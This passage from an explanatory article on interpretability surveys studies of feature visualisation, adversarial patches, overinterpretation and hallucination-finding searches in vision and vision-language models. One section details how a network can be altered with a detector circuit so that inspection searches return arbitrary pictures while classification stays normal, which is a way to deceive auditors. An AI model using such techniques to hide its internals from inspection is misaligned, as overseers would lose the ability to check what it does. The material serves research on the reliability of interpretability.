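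The circles suggested that the network mistakes a bee with colourful balls for a fly. But a synthesised patch can also contain a pattern that people don't notice, and that pattern might fool the network instead. To rule this out, the researchers looked for a real object with coloured circles and pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network gave "bee" a probability of 55% before the change and "fly" a probability of 97% after it. Nobody had optimised the traffic light photograph to fool the network, so a hidden pattern is a very unlikely explanation.

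Pasting something into a photograph doesn't usually have such a large effect. When the researchers pasted shrunken photographs of various target classes into random photographs, the network's average confidence in the target was only 0.24%. However, a bee already looks a lot like a fly, so the traffic light didn't have to change much.

The researchers also tried up to ten real patches for most of their attacks, and showed only the six of 50 photographs on which the target's confidence rose most. These results confirm that the weakness exists but don't show how common it is. Pasting many different objects of the same size into all 50 photographs would give a fairer estimate and show whether the traffic light works partly by covering the bee.

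They later automated the choice of object with a method called SNAFUE, which searches a collection of photographs for patches that affect the network's internal features in much the same way as the synthesised ones. SNAFUE was one of the best methods on the 12 planted triggers, but it found only one of the four secret triggers. The boxing gloves also came from this method.

### Networks altered to show the wrong picture

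Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network can classify photographs normally while a search on it produces an arbitrary picture. They took Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, and added a small detector that outputs E = 1 for a photograph and E = 0 for an image from a search. Suppose F is the network's original score for "feather" and D is its score for "donut". The altered network reports a new feather score, A, which it computes as follows:

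B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals the original feather score. During a search, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals the donut score. Anyone who searches for "feather" will therefore get a donut.

The detector was right 99.49% of the time, an easy task because the search starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. When the researchers used this method to make the search produce the wrong picture for every class, accuracy on ImageNet only fell from 69.15% to 68.74%. They could also make the search produce the Mona Lisa.

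Their second method needs no detector. A search usually activates a network's internal units much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that switch on only at those extreme levels. In one layer of a ResNet-50, searches on all 512 units then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

A company could use such tricks to mislead an outside inspector who relied on these pictures, but nobody would build a donut circuit by accident. To test whether unaltered networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how Inception-V1 processes photographs and images produced by the search. At each layer, they ranked the units by how strongly an image activated them and measured how well the rankings for two images agreed. They scaled the scores so that two photographs of the same class averaged 1 and two photographs of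 different classes averaged 0.

In the first two thirds of the network, pictures made for a class had a similarity score of about 0 with photographs of that class. This means that the layers' responses to a synthesised cat were no closer to their responses to a photograph of a cat than their responses to a photograph of a pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such pictures do not explain how networks process natural images.

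That conclusion seems a little too strong. The measure covers every unit in a layer, including those that respond to background and colour, which are very odd in these pictures. A picture could activate most units differently from a photograph and still correctly show that whiskers raise the "cat" score. But the result is a good reason not to assume that the network handles the whole picture as it would a photograph.

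*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) guides the search with statistics of the features that real images produce. Its images may well do better on this check, but that would be partly because the search optimizes for something close to what the check measures.

### What the highest-scoring image leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from the extremes of a score. Suppose someone knows which images give a function f its highest and lowest values, and what those values are, and wants to predict f for every other image. For neural networks in general, whatever rule they use, there is a function with the same extremes for which the largest error is at least

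(f_max − f_min) / 2

Always guessing the midpoint does just as well. Knowing that the network was trained to minimise its errors doesn't remove the problem.

Even linear classifiers have this problem to some extent. The four-pixel classifier from the first section had weights of +2, −2, +2 and −2, clockwise from the top left, and the search on it ended in a checkerboard with a score of 4. A second classifier with weights of +3.9, −3.9, +0.1 and −0.1 gives the same checkerboard the same score, and both give the reversed checkerboard −4. But if the left half of the image is white and the right half is black, the first classifier's score is 0, which gives class A a probability of 0.5, while the second's is 3.8, which gives it a probability of 0.978. The checkerboard doesn't show that the second classifier almost ignores the bottom two pixels.

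The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that the pictures usually mislead. Researchers also usually know more than the two extremes, since they can start the search in different places and test the network on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these pictures to come up with ideas, then confirming those ideas with other methods, which is how the traffic light experiment worked.

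### Keeping a few real pixels

A search can also delete pixels instead of changing them. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, started with a real photograph and repeatedly removed the pixels that the network's confidence depended on least, replacing them with a neutral value. They looked for a small set of pixels S for which

p(class | S) ≥ τ

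where τ is the required confidence. The remaining pixels keep their original colours and positions, so nothing in them comes from a gradient step.

On CIFAR-10, networks needed few of a photograph's pixels to classify it. A ResNet18 that got 95.2% of whole photographs right got 94.8% right from the best 5% of the pixels, about 51 out of 1,024. With a random 5%, it got 10% right, which is chance. Four people who saw 100 of the reduced images got 19.2% right on average, whereas people get about 94% of whole photographs right. The researchers call this overinterpretation, which means that a network finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing meaningful.

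An Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet needed on average about 9% of a photograph's pixels to classify it with 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the edges of the photograph and outside the object. For a pizza, they came mainly from the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they came from the sky. As in the dumbbell example, the network relied on the object's surroundings, but here the pixels come from a real photograph.

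But an image with 95% of its pixels missing looks more like the scattered dots that Gupta and colleagues used to fool networks than like a real photograph, even if every remaining pixel is real. Like those dots, it mostly affects the network it came from. Another ResNet18 classified only 25.8% of the reduced images correctly. As with fooling images, the pixels that are enough for a confident label may not be the ones the network relies on when it classifies the full pizza photo.

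Carter and colleagues argue that the patterns are genuine, because new networks trained on just 5% of each photograph's pixels reached 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first network used the whole test photograph to select which pixels to keep, so the selection may have encoded its prediction. If it tended to keep the top edge for ships and the corners for frogs, the new network could learn the labels from the positions alone. Training on random pixels avoids this problem and still gave 51.3% accuracy, so a few scattered pixels do contain a fair amount of class information that people would struggle to use.

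An adversarially trained network also classified nearly empty images confidently, so robust training doesn't prevent overinterpretation. Like Ilyas and colleagues, Carter and colleagues warn against methods that favour explanations people expect to see. If a network relies on scattered pixels at the edge of a photograph, an accurate picture of what it uses should look meaningless to people.

### Checking newer models on real photographs

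More recent studies build confirmation into the search. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for images that make vision-language models report an object that isn't there. They asked questions such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and adjusted the input to a diffusion model to minimise

−log p("Yes") − log(1 − p(object))

where the first probability comes from the vision-language model and the second from a separate object detector. The second term stops the search from simply drawing a leopard.

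The method uses the synthesised image to find similar real photographs in a web collection of several billion images, then removes any in which the detector finds even slight signs of the object. If the model still answers "Yes" to one of the remaining photographs, the method retrieves 50 more like it to see whether the error is systematic. This search showed that PaliGemma, one of the three models tested, can answer "Yes" to the leopard question when shown photographs of beads. Augustin and colleagues suspect a connection with leopard-patterned beads, though the beads in these photographs didn't have that pattern.

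Across 380 objects and three models, they found about 950,000 such photographs in more than 19,000 groups. They checked 3,800 of PaliGemma's by eye and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were unclear, so most of the errors are real. When they skipped the image search and had a language model suggest misleading scenes instead, they found 99,300 photographs for PaliGemma, compared with 221,700 with the search. The search also found stranger errors, such as another model reporting a dam in images of cartoon frogs.

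The method keeps only the photographs that fool the model, so these totals aren't error rates. The photographs fooled stronger models less often, with an average of 18% fooling Qwen2-VL-72B and 11% fooling a version of Llama 3.2. All of these models are now old. The confirmation is still much better than in the dumbbell case, because the photographs are real and unaltered. But it doesn't show which part of a photograph causes the error. To find out, researchers would have to remove the beads and ask about the leopard again.

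*DEXTER* (2025) searches over words instead of pixels, looking for ones that make the image generator Stable Diffusion produce pictures that a classifier assigns to the target class. It then generates 100 new pictures from those words and counts how many get the label. For "tiger", other prompts also worked easily. For "snorkel", its words triggered the label much more often than the alternatives did, and the pictures showed other things that the classifier associates with snorkels. The count confirms that the words work for more than one picture, but all 100 pictures come from the same generator, so real photographs would be a better test.

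*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026) looks for the same kind of flaw without making any images. It traces the connections between features inside a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and flags a feature as spurious if it strongly influences a class but rarely appears with it. The paper gives examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird". The result depends on which photographs are used to count how often a feature and a class appear together. If every photograph of a dumbbell included an arm, this method wouldn't flag the arm, so finding the flaw would still require photographs of dumbbells on their own.
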